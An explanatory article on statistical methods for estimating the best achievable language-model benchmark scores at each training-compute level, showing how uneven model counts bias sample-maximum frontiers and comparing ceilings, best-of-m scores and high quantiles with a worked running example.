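# Estimating the best achievable AI performance at each level of training compute when some levels have far more models than others

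## What a capability frontier is and where the data come from

A capability frontier is a curve that shows the best score AI models can achieve on a test at each level of training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers use these curves to plan training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate what future models will do. The curves can also inform decisions about which models a law should cover. Analysts usually draw a frontier by plotting every known model's score against its training compute and tracing a line along the top of the points. But some compute levels have hundreds of models and others have a dozen, and the best of hundreds tends to outscore the best of a dozen even when compute makes no difference to scores.

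### Training compute and scores

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, using methods such as worked examples of following instructions or rewards for correct answers. Anyone who can download a base model can post-train it and publish the result, called a derivative. Popular base models have hundreds of derivatives.

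Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications, used in pre-training. For most language models, it is approximately six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each token takes two operations per parameter to process, plus about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

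These numbers vary so widely that analysts nearly always plot them on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times more compute. The smallest open models are near 10²⁰. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The compute behind notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A compute level is a range on this scale narrow enough that we can reasonably compare the models within it as equals.

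The score is usually the share of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects, MATH Level 5 consists of hard competition math problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer.

### Why equal compute does not give equal scores

Two base models with almost identical training compute can perform very differently. In the data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), Yi-6B and CodeLlama-7B each used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice knowledge test, Yi-6B scores 64% and CodeLlama-7B 31%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, CodeLlama-7B leads with 34% to Yi-6B's 16%. The obvious reason is the training data, since CodeLlama's developers trained it on a lot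 of extra code. Differences in architecture, learning rate and other settings, post-training quality, and random variation between runs also add to the spread.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The developer's identity and the field's general progress over time together explained roughly another fifth, leaving almost half to factors specific to individual models.

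They also expressed the remaining variation in units of compute. Among models from major developers, after adjusting for who made a model and when, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. On their fitted curve, that is the difference between scoring 30% and scoring about 60% with the same compute. Some of this spread will come from errors in the compute figures and some from models that specialise in other things, but it is still very wide for a single line to summarise.

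Post-training widens the range of scores at a given level of compute far more on some benchmarks than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares official base models with the top of the range that derivatives reach at the same compute. The base models were close to the top on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

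### One compute level as a distribution

It helps to forget the curve for a moment and look at a single compute level. Suppose ten models there have these scores, in percent:

31, 34, 36, 37, 39, 40, 41, 43, 46, 58

The mean is 40.5. The sample maximum, the highest observed score, is 58. The τ-quantile is the score that a fraction τ of the models score at or below. Nine of the ten models here score 46 or less, so the 0.9-quantile is 46.

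If the top model had scored 48 instead of 58, the maximum would drop by ten points and the mean by one, but the 0.9-quantile would not change. The maximum is set by one model, while a quantile slightly below the top depends on how many models reach that score and hardly at all on how far the best one exceeds it.

The 0.98-quantile of these ten scores is 58, the same as the maximum, because no lower score has at least 98% of the models at or below it. With this way of counting, the 0.98-quantile can differ from the maximum only when there are at least 50 models.

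The ten scores are also only a sample from the distribution of scores that models at this compute level would get if many more teams trained them with the methods of the time. This distribution has its own mean and quantiles. If Y is a model's score and z is the logarithm of its training compute, the conditional τ-quantile q(z) is the score for which P(Y ≤ q(z) | z) = τ. It is harder to say whether the distribution also has a meaningful maximum. To get a frontier, one picks a feature of the upper end of the distribution, estimates it at each compute level and connects the estimates. People who pick different features will get different frontiers from the same data, even if none of them makes a mistake.

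### Who needs one

A laboratory with a fixed budget wants to know what score it can achieve. Zhang and colleagues ask what accuracy is attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute and current post-training practice. The average score of all models trained with that much compute is a poor guide for a competent team, since it includes hobby projects and models built for other purposes.

Forecasters care about frontier performance because the most capable models tend to matter most. However, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting it directly than to predicting average performance.

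Economists and others who measure technical progress use the same curve to find the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Mertens and colleagues chose a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, and found that the compute required fell 50-fold among major developers over the period they studied. When they included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. The larger fall may reflect real advances by small developers. But a larger pool of models is also more likely to include one that reaches the score with unusually little compute, just as it is more likely to include one with an unusually high score.

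The capability frontier also matters for laws that set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. A compute threshold works well only if models below it lack the capabilities that worry legislators. Whether they do depends on the best models just below the threshold, so knowing the average trend is not enough.

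### How a frontier differs from a scaling law

A capability frontier is easy to confuse with a scaling law. An ordinary scaling law describes a single training recipe. A team trains the same kind of model at several sizes and fits a straight line, log E = α + β log C, where E is the model's error and C is its training compute. For scores between 0 and 100%, researchers often replace the line with an S-shaped curve, which levels off at both ends. Either way, α and β apply only to that model family and that measure. As Ruan and colleagues point out, an open model family typically comes in only three to five sizes, so the fit uses very few points. A good fit can show how well this recipe would perform with more compute, but not whether another recipe would do better with the same compute.

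Ruan and colleagues wanted a scaling law that holds across model families, without having to train new models. They took 77 base models from 21 families and reduced their scores on eight benchmarks to a few summary numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first of these numbers, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family where compute was known and comparable, it rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line differed between families. On this account, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and ability predicts performance on harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues call the result an observational scaling law.

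It is a good tool for predicting how a particular model will do on a task it hasn't yet been tried on. But like the regression by Mertens and colleagues, it describes the typical relationship, and models fall on both sides of the fitted curve. A frontier is the upper edge of that scatter. Sliding the average curve upwards by a fixed amount gives this edge only if the scatter is equally wide at every compute level. It won't be on a hard benchmark, where small models all score close to zero while large ones range from poor to excellent.

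Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute quite often score below those trained with less, while the upper edge of post-trained models' scores rises much more consistently with compute.

### Three kinds of sample

The cleanest data come from a controlled training sweep, in which one team trains all the models and deliberately varies their size and settings. The team knows almost exactly how much compute each run used and has a record of the runs that failed. It also knows the search effort, meaning how many models, recipes or settings it tried at each compute level to get the scores it reports. However, few teams can afford many runs at many scales, and almost none can afford them near the top of the compute range.

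Public leaderboards cover many models, but they aren't controlled experiments. The main one for this purpose is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025 and which tested thousands of downloadable models in the same way. Most entries are derivatives, and Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of them to 211 base models. Analysts assign each derivative the training compute of its base model, so derivatives of the same base form a vertical stripe on a plot of performance against compute. People choose which models to submit, so nobody knows how much effort went into searching for good derivatives of each base.

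The leaderboard had no closed models, which companies offer only as a service and which include most of the strongest models. Their developers seldom publish training compute, so outsiders estimate it. *Estimation*, a guide to the model database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, describes two main methods. One calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they probably achieved, and the training time. The guide gives 90% ranges for these estimates, from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the worst-documented.

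In mid-2025 Epoch AI could identify only 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It had inferred the compute for some of them from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to study how scores depend on compute. Outside estimates for the same model can also differ widely. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used 10²⁷·⁶, which is about 60 times more and well above the figure that Our World in Data now gives for GPT-6 Astra. They took their estimate from another public list and acknowledged the uncertainty. When they reran their analysis without the models from that list, compute remained the main driver of performance at the frontier. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch counts as notable still have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

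Different data sources have few models at different levels of compute. Leaderboards include many small models because these are cheap to fine-tune. Databases of notable models leave out many small models because, as Epoch AI observes, models trained with less compute are less likely to be notable or publicly documented.

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues shows how unevenly a leaderboard's models are spread across base models. For each period, they counted the models built on each base and listed every base with at least ten. The table gives five of these bases. The compute figures come from Ruan and colleagues, except the one for Qwen2.5-14B, which is scaled down from Epoch AI's figure for Qwen2.5-72B, assuming both were trained on the same amount of text.

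| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Models up to June 2024 | Models, January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 24 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 167 | 197 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1.5 × 10²⁴ | under 10 | 185 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 26 | under 10 |

Some of the unevenness is across levels of training compute. Up to June 2024, only two of the listed base models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they had 38 derivatives, while Llama-3-8B had 167. The base models with the most derivatives also change over time. By early 2025, Qwen2.5-14B, which did not appear in the first period, had 185 derivatives, while Llama-2-70B had fallen to 10.

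The largest contrast in the first period is between two base models with nearly the same training compute, Llama-3-8B with 167 derivatives and Llama-2-70B with 14. Llama-3-8B is a small model that Meta trained for a long time, and Llama-2-70B is a large one that it trained briefly. Any analysis by compute level will pool their derivatives. Llama-3-8B accounts for 92% of that pool, so the top scores mostly reflect what people managed to do with one base model. If the two groups are kept separate, the 0.98-quantile means something different for each, because it is the fourth-best of 167 scores but the best of 14.

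## Why the best observed score rises with the number of models

If derivatives of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B had the same distribution of scores, the best of the 167 Llama-3-8B derivatives would still have a 92% chance of beating the best of the 14 Llama-2-70B derivatives. This is because each of the 181 models would be equally likely to score highest, and 167/181 is 92%. The probability is the same for any distribution, as long as there are no ties, but the size of the gap between the two best scores depends on the distribution's shape.

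### The distribution of the maximum

Let F(y) be the chance that a randomly drawn model at some compute level scores y or less. The best of n models scores y or less only if all n of them do. If the models are independent, meaning that one model's score carries no information about another's, the chances multiply:

P(maximum ≤ y) = F(y)ⁿ

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applies this formula when researchers train a model n times with randomly chosen settings and report the best result. It responds to *Show Your Work* (2019), which pointed out that the best score from such a search is itself random, and recommended reporting how its expected value grows with the number of tries.

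If only one model in fifty exceeds a score y, then F(y) = 0.98. The chance that at least one of 5 models exceeds y is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. That chance rises to 33% with 20 models, 87% with 100, and nearly 100% with 500.

The average size of the best score depends on the distribution. For a normal distribution (the bell curve) there is no simple formula, but statisticians have had tables for a century. Rosser, in *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population*, puts the expected maximum at 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. (Rosser took the values above 20 draws from a table that L. H. C. Tippett published in 1925.) Call this number e(n). Shifting or stretching a normal distribution shifts or stretches its maximum in the same way, so for any mean μ and standard deviation σ:

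expected maximum = μ + σ × e(n)

The expected best score keeps rising with the number of draws, but more and more slowly. Going from 100 draws to 500 adds 0.53 standard deviations, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.20. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound, which is much too high for small n but shows how slow the growth is. With ten billion draws, the expected best score is still only 6.45 standard deviations above the mean.

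Real models are rarely independent. If 500 derivatives share a base model, and the choice of base accounts for half of the variance in scores, their expected maximum is only 2.15 standard deviations above the mean, which is what about 39 independent models would reach. A raw count of models can therefore greatly overstate the effective number of independent models.

### Three kinds of tail

Scores may not be normally distributed. The maximum of n scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, may still settle into a fixed distribution as n grows. If it does, a classic theorem in statistics guarantees that this distribution belongs to one of three families. The family depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, where the highest scores lie.

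The table gives the expected maximum for one example of each, in standard deviations above the mean. The bounded example is a uniform distribution, where every score between two limits is equally likely. The heavy-tailed example is a Pareto distribution where doubling a score divides the chance that a model exceeds it by eight.

| Models | Bounded (uniform) | Normal | Heavy-tailed (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|---|
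| 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 1.87 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 5.53 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 3.04 | 10.68 |

The choice of score distribution hardly affects the expected best score among five models, but it greatly affects the expected best among 500. Five scores provide little evidence about which distribution is right.

In the bounded case, the best observed score gradually approaches a ceiling and effectively stops rising. How fast it approaches depends on how many models score just below the ceiling. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) derives this rate for an equivalent problem in economics, estimating the most that firms can produce from a given input by looking at the best firms observed. If firms are common right up to the limit, quadrupling the sample halves the typical gap between the best observed output and the true limit. If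 firms become scarcer near the limit, with density proportional to the square of the distance from it, halving the gap takes sixteen times as many firms.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, but this limit affects the best observed score only when many models are already close to it. If the average is 30% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the limit is almost nine standard deviations above the average and has no practical effect on the best score among 500 models. On an easy benchmark where many models score close to 100%, extra models raise the best score very little, and it is nearly the same at every compute level.

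A few models with scores inflated by cheating or luck are enough to produce something like the heavy-tailed case. Zhang and colleagues describe a derivative of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, that scored 83% on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The next-best derivative of the same base scored 36%. On MATH Level 5, the corresponding scores were 48% and 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but the model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests it may have been tuned to score well on benchmarks. They argue that when a method really works, several teams usually reproduce the gain, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions. If one derivative in 200 had been trained on the answers, a group of 5 would contain such a model about 2% of the time and a group of 500 about 92% of the time.

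### A noisy statistic

The best score also varies a lot from sample to sample. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best score is 0.67 times that of a single model's score with five models, and still 0.37 times with 500. The standard deviation of the average score falls much faster, from 0.45 to 0.045 times that of a single model's score. With 500 models, the best score is therefore about eight times noisier than the average.

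Error bars are also hard to get right. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which an analyst draws new samples from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and sees how much the answer changes. This works badly for maxima because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 50 scores, based on the results of real neural networks, and found that its 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 tries contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

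Some of the rise in the best score comes from measurement error, because the highest-scoring model tends to be one whose error was positive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) demonstrates this on Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. This gap is unsurprising, since the site's margins of error were about 20 points either way, but a developer who published only the higher-rated copy would have moved up the ranking without improving the model. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true rating.

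### The running example

The running example is an invented data set of 625 models across four compute levels. The true score distribution at each level is known, so we can measure how much all this distorts a frontier. Scores at each level are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With each tenfold increase in training compute, the true mean rises by 0.10 and the number of models falls.

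| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | True mean | Expected maximum | Standard deviation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 500 | 0.30 | 0.543 | 0.030 |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.40 | 0.601 | 0.034 |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 0.50 | 0.649 | 0.042 |
| 10²⁵ | 5 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.054 |

The exact numbers are made up, but the number of models does fall as training compute rises. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's count of 33 at or above 10²⁵. These counts leave out derivatives and many small models, so the real imbalance is probably greater.

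An analyst who fits a straight line to only the four expected maxima would estimate a gain of 0.05 per tenfold increase in compute, half the true rate. Between the lowest and highest levels, the mean rises by 0.30, but the boost from having many models shrinks by 0.15.

The error gets worse when the analyst extrapolates. At 10²⁶ FLOP the line predicts a score of about 0.75, which is roughly right for the best of two models. The true mean there would be 0.70, so the best of five would average 0.79 and the best of 500 would average 0.94. Extending the line amounts to assuming that the number of models will keep falling as compute rises. The line reaches a score of 0.80 at about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but five models trained with a tenth as much compute would be enough on average.

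Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't solve the problem. The fitted slope in any one sample typically differs from 0.05 by about 0.02, and a larger sample would reduce that variation somewhat. But with ten times as many models at every level, the expected slope would still be only about 0.06.

The best observed score rises with the number of models, and Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason not to fit a frontier to the best score in each range of compute. Such a fit mixes real changes in the distribution of scores with differences in how many models people trained, how hard they searched for good settings and how readily they discarded weak runs.

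### When the bias reverses or disappears

If the counts in the running example are reversed, so that there are 5 models at 10²² FLOP and 500 at 10²⁵, the expected maxima become 0.393, 0.549, 0.701 and 0.843. The line's slope is then 0.15, which is too steep, and it predicts an almost perfect score at 10²⁶. Counts like these could arise if developers search hardest when they train their largest models, because a small improvement there is worth the most money.

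The number of models can also rise and then fall as compute increases. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues list for October to December 2024, there were 22 derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, 43 of Llama-3.2-3B, 65 of Llama-3.1-8B and 14 of Llama-3.1-70B. If the scores for each base model were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, the change in counts alone would add 0.035 to the best score between the 1B and 8B models and subtract 0.052 between the 8B and 70B models. The frontier would look too steep at first and too flat later, which readers could easily mistake for diminishing returns to compute.

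If every level has the same number of independent models and the same spread, the bias in the slope disappears. The best score at each level is still above that level's mean, but by the same amount at every level, so the frontier is parallel to the line through the means.

Even when every compute level has the same number of models, the measured trend depends on that number if the spread of scores changes with compute. Suppose the standard deviation in the running example rose from 0.05 to 0.11 in equal steps. The best of five would then improve by 0.12 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best of 100 by 0.15. Both figures are correct, because the frontier for five tries differs from the frontier for 100. The number of tries can even change which method wins. Tang and colleagues compared a simple neural network with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order, on sorting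 news articles by topic. They found that the LSTM was harder to tune but overtook the simpler network once both had had enough tries.

### Two checks

The first check is to plot the best score against the number of models. Plotting one point per compute level can be badly misleading. In the running example, the levels with more models have less compute, so the plot can't separate the effects of the two. The best scores are lowest where there are the most models, which might wrongly suggest that extra models don't raise the best score.

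The plot works better within a single level. The analyst draws random groups of different sizes from the same models and plots the average best score against group size. At 10²² FLOP in the running example, the average rises from 0.393 for groups of 5 to 0.449 for 20, 0.501 for 100 and 0.543 for all 500. If the curve is still rising at the largest group size, the best score depends heavily on the number of models. A flat curve suggests either that scores have reached a ceiling or that the models are too alike for more of them to help, but the plot can't show which. At a level with only five models, the curve is too short to be much use.

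The second check is to subsample every level down to the smallest count, which is five in the running example. The analyst draws five models at random from each level, records the best score, repeats this many times and averages the results. The expected averages are 0.393, 0.493, 0.593 and 0.693, which rise by the correct 0.10 at every step. A line through them predicts 0.793 at 10²⁶, which is the expected best score of five models at that level. If the slope changes a lot after subsampling, as it does here, the uneven counts caused much of the original frontier's shape.

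There is no need to do the random draws, because Tang and colleagues give a formula for the average over every possible group. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The j-th score is the best in a group of m whenever the other m − 1 members all come from the j − 1 scores below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

C(j − 1, m − 1) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the ten scores 31, 34, 36, 37, 39, 40, 41, 43, 46 and 58, the average best of five is 51.1. The 58 is in half of all possible groups, so it has a weight of one half. In general the top score has a weight of m/n. With 500 models and groups of five that is only 1%, so a single freak result does little damage.

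The level with the fewest models, however, has only five, so there is only one possible group of five and the top score has a weight of 1. Subsampling therefore does not reduce the noise there. In the running example, the best score at 10²⁵ has a standard deviation of 0.054, more than half the true gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and this point strongly influences any extrapolation. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) finds that Tang and colleagues' formula is unbiased but has higher variance than two alternatives. This trade-off matters when the best of a fixed number of models is used as the frontier itself.

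Subsampling also equalises the number of models only among those the analyst can see. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private models there between January and March 2025, and the startup Reka had one. The site let some developers publish the score of their preferred variant and withhold the rest. In the paper's simulations, this selective publication could make a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one.

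Suppose each of the five models at 10²⁵ FLOP in the running example were the best of 20 private attempts, while developers at the other levels published every attempt. The top level would then contain 100 attempts, and its expected maximum would be 0.80 instead of 0.69. Subsampling to five models would not change that maximum and would give a slope of 0.13, so a method that is exactly right when all attempts are published would exaggerate the effect of compute. Private variants of one model are usually more alike than independent models, which would make the error smaller, but we cannot tell how much smaller from the published scores.

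Comparing the same number of models at each compute level doesn't control for developer skill. If experienced laboratories trained all five models at 10²⁵ FLOP and hobbyists trained most of those at 10²² FLOP, the gap between the best of five at each level would still reflect differences in skill as well as compute.

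## Choosing a target: the ceiling, the best of a fixed number, or a high quantile

The best observed score at a given level of training compute depends on how many models people happened to train there, so it is a poor definition of "best achievable". Three definitions are better. The ceiling is the highest score that any model at that compute level could get. The best-of-m score is the expected highest score among m models picked at random at that level, where the analyst chooses m. The τ-quantile is the score that a fraction τ of models at that level do not exceed. These can give very different frontiers on the same data, so the choice should depend on what the frontier is for.

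### The ceiling

The ceiling is the right target when a single success is enough to answer the question. Suppose legislators exempt models below a compute threshold because they believe such models can't help anyone build a chemical weapon. One exempt model that can help proves them wrong, even if 499 others can't. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) similarly argues that one verified case of an AI product giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it happens.

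Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. If five models picked at random at some compute level all lack an ability, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of models at that level have it. After 500 failures, that limit drops to 0.6%. The highest compute levels have the fewest models, so failures there are the weakest evidence that an ability is rare.

The success also has to be genuine. The Llama-3.2-1B derivative's 83% score on BBH is not evidence about small models if its developer trained it on the answers. Even without cheating, the top score on a noisy test is usually too high. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers from each of 21 models to every question in 16 benchmarks, to estimate how well a system would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to get it right. Choosing the model with the best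 average over its ten answers to each question overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%, because some of the winners had been lucky. An evaluator can remove this luck by retesting the top model on fresh questions.

The ceiling is harder to treat as a number to estimate. In the running example, scores are normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no upper end. With enough models, near-perfect scores would appear at all four compute levels, so the only ceiling is the limit of the test, and a frontier drawn through it would be flat. Real distributions may have lower ceilings, but a few scores are weak evidence of where those ceilings are. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) does estimate the best possible score, with a confidence interval, but only for one model design and a fixed range of training settings, and it assumes a particular shape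 for the upper tail. Nobody can specify a similar range that covers every recipe developers might invent.

In safety testing, the ceiling tends to be defined by effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says tests should measure what a model could do after as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. It notes that someone could always improve the result further, so there is no clear place to stop, and how much effort is appropriate remains an open question. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers similarly requires signatories to use testing methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Once an evaluator has decided what resources the bad actor has, the target is a best-of-m score with a large m.

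### The best of a fixed number

If a laboratory can afford ten training runs, the best-of-ten score roughly estimates how good its best model is likely to be, provided its runs resemble the models in the data. The average score would be too low, and the ceiling assumes unlimited runs. Using the best of the same number m at every compute level also removes the effect of uneven model counts. Economists compare firms using a closely related measure, the order-m frontier.

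Evaluators already use the best of a fixed number of attempts to score single models. In pass@5, a model is counted as solving a question if at least one of its five attempts is correct. The Future of Life Institute lists pass@5 among the results developers report from tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The measure's name includes the number of attempts, which readers can't learn from a maximum reported alone.

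The weakness of a best-of-m score is that somebody has to choose m, and the same m may bring models closer to their ceiling at some scales than at others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that good training settings are rarer for small models than for large ones. With 4 settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A best-of-4 frontier would therefore place small models further below their ceiling than large ones.

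### A high quantile

The true value of a quantile doesn't depend on how many models are observed. In the running example, the true 0.98-quantile at 10²² FLOP is 0.464. Collecting more models there makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change this value. A quantile is therefore a good target for describing a large population of models or checking whether a new release is unusually good for its compute.

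A quantile does depend on which models are in the population. If hobbyists added 500 very weak models to the 500 at 10²² FLOP, the 0.98-quantile would fall from 0.464 to 0.440, although nobody had become worse at training models. The best-of-m score would also fall, because random picks would include more weak models, but the ceiling would not change.

### Converting between tries and quantiles

The best of m independent models scores y or less with probability F(y)ᵐ, where F(y) is the chance that one model does. The median best of m is the score at which this probability is one half:

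F(y)ᵐ = 0.5, so F(y) = 0.5^(1/m)

The median best of m is therefore the 0.5^(1/m)-quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

| Number of tries, m | Matching quantile level, τ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 0.966 |
| 34 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.993 |
| 500 | 0.9986 |

To convert a quantile level τ to a number of tries, divide ln 0.5 by ln τ. A τ of 0.95 gives about 14 tries, 0.98 gives 34 and 0.99 gives 69. An analyst who picks a quantile level has in effect picked a number of tries, and that number is often easier to argue about than the level.

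The conversion is exact for the median best of m, but the mean is usually slightly different. For the best of five models at 10²² FLOP in the running example, the median is 0.390 and the mean is 0.393.

The conversion also assumes that the tries are independent draws from the same population as the quantile. Thirty-four derivatives of one base model are not independent, and they could easily all fall short if the base is weak. If every published model is the best of 20 attempts and the other 19 stay private, the 0.98-quantile of published scores corresponds to the median best of about 690 attempts rather than 34.

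This is how the targets compare in the running example:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Expected sample maximum | Expected best of 5 | True 0.98-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 500 | 0.543 | 0.393 | 0.464 |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.664 |
| 10²⁵ | 5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.764 |

The best of five and the 0.98-quantile both rise by the true 0.10 for each tenfold increase in compute, while the sample maximum rises by only 0.05. But an analyst can't estimate the quantile directly from the five models at 10²⁵ FLOP, because there is only a 10% chance that any of them reaches its value of 0.764. The estimate has to come from a curve fitted across all the levels. The best of five can be estimated from those five models alone, although the estimate is noisy.

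### The case for quantiles over maxima

Zhang and colleagues use the 0.98-quantile, and they give four reasons for preferring it to the best score observed at each compute level.

Uneven model counts across compute levels affect the maximum score but not the true quantile. They can still affect an estimate of the quantile, because with fewer than 50 models the sample 0.98-quantile is the highest score. The quantile's advantage over the maximum therefore depends on having many models or a good fitted curve.

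They also like that anyone can check a quantile estimate. If the boundary is right, 98% of models at each compute level should score at or below it, and an analyst can count how many do. A curve for the median best of m can be checked too, since the best model in half of all new groups of m should score above it, but a curve through the raw maxima gives no such prediction. This argument therefore favors a quantile over raw maxima, but not over the best of a fixed number.

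In their own experiments, the observed share of models at or below the boundary was typically within one or two percentage points of 98%. But if the true share is 96%, twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended, and the boundary matches the median best of 17 tries instead of 34.

Outliers are another reason, because a single contaminated model can set the maximum. Suppose there are 100 models at a compute level and cheating raises the top score by 0.30. The maximum rises by 0.30, the estimated best of five rises by 0.015, and the sample 0.98-quantile does not change.

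Finally, Zhang and colleagues argue that people usually care about what a reasonably competitive team can reliably reach with a given amount of compute, "without assuming arbitrarily many parallel bets", rather than the best model anyone has trained with it. This seems right for planning a training budget, but it is the wrong standard for the legislators worried about chemical weapons, because they need to know about even one exceptional model.

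Zhang and colleagues add that their boundary describes the models they could observe. If a rarely used type of model does better at the same compute, the true boundary is higher than their estimate.

### What "with high probability" would require

A randomly chosen model has a 98% chance of scoring at or below the 98th-percentile boundary, so its chance of reaching the boundary is about 2%. For such a model, a high quantile therefore doesn't answer the question Zhang and colleagues say it matches, which is what performance a developer can expect to achieve "with high probability".

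A developer's chance of reaching the 0.98-quantile rises slowly with the number of models it tries. If it drew models at random, it would need 34 for an even chance, 114 for a 90% chance and about 150 for a 95% chance.

A single random model has a 95% probability of scoring at least the 0.05-quantile. At 10²⁵ FLOP in the running example, this is 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the 0.98-quantile. The gap equals the gain from almost three tenfold increases in compute. The best of five tries has a 95% probability of scoring at least 0.61, and the best of twenty has the same probability of scoring at least 0.69.

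A serious team can be expected to score higher than a random entry on a leaderboard full of hobby projects, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a team's models vary as much as everyone else's but score one standard deviation higher on average. Each of its models has a 15% chance of reaching the boundary, and the team needs 19 tries for a 95% chance of at least one reaching it. If its average is two standard deviations higher, each model has a 48% chance and five tries are enough. But for a single run to have a 95% chance, the team's average would have to be 3.7 standard deviations above everyone else's.

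So the phrase may be roughly true for a very good team with a modest search budget, but we can't tell from the boundary whether a particular team is that good. It is safer to say that about one in fifty models in the data reaches this level for its compute.

### Estimating the best of m

Tang and colleagues' formula for subsampling estimates the best-of-m score for any m up to the number of scores, n. An equivalent way to write its weight for the i-th lowest score is

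[C(i, m) − C(i − 1, m)] / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first term counts the groups of m that contain none of the scores above the i-th. Subtracting the groups that also leave out the i-th score gives the number in which it is the best.

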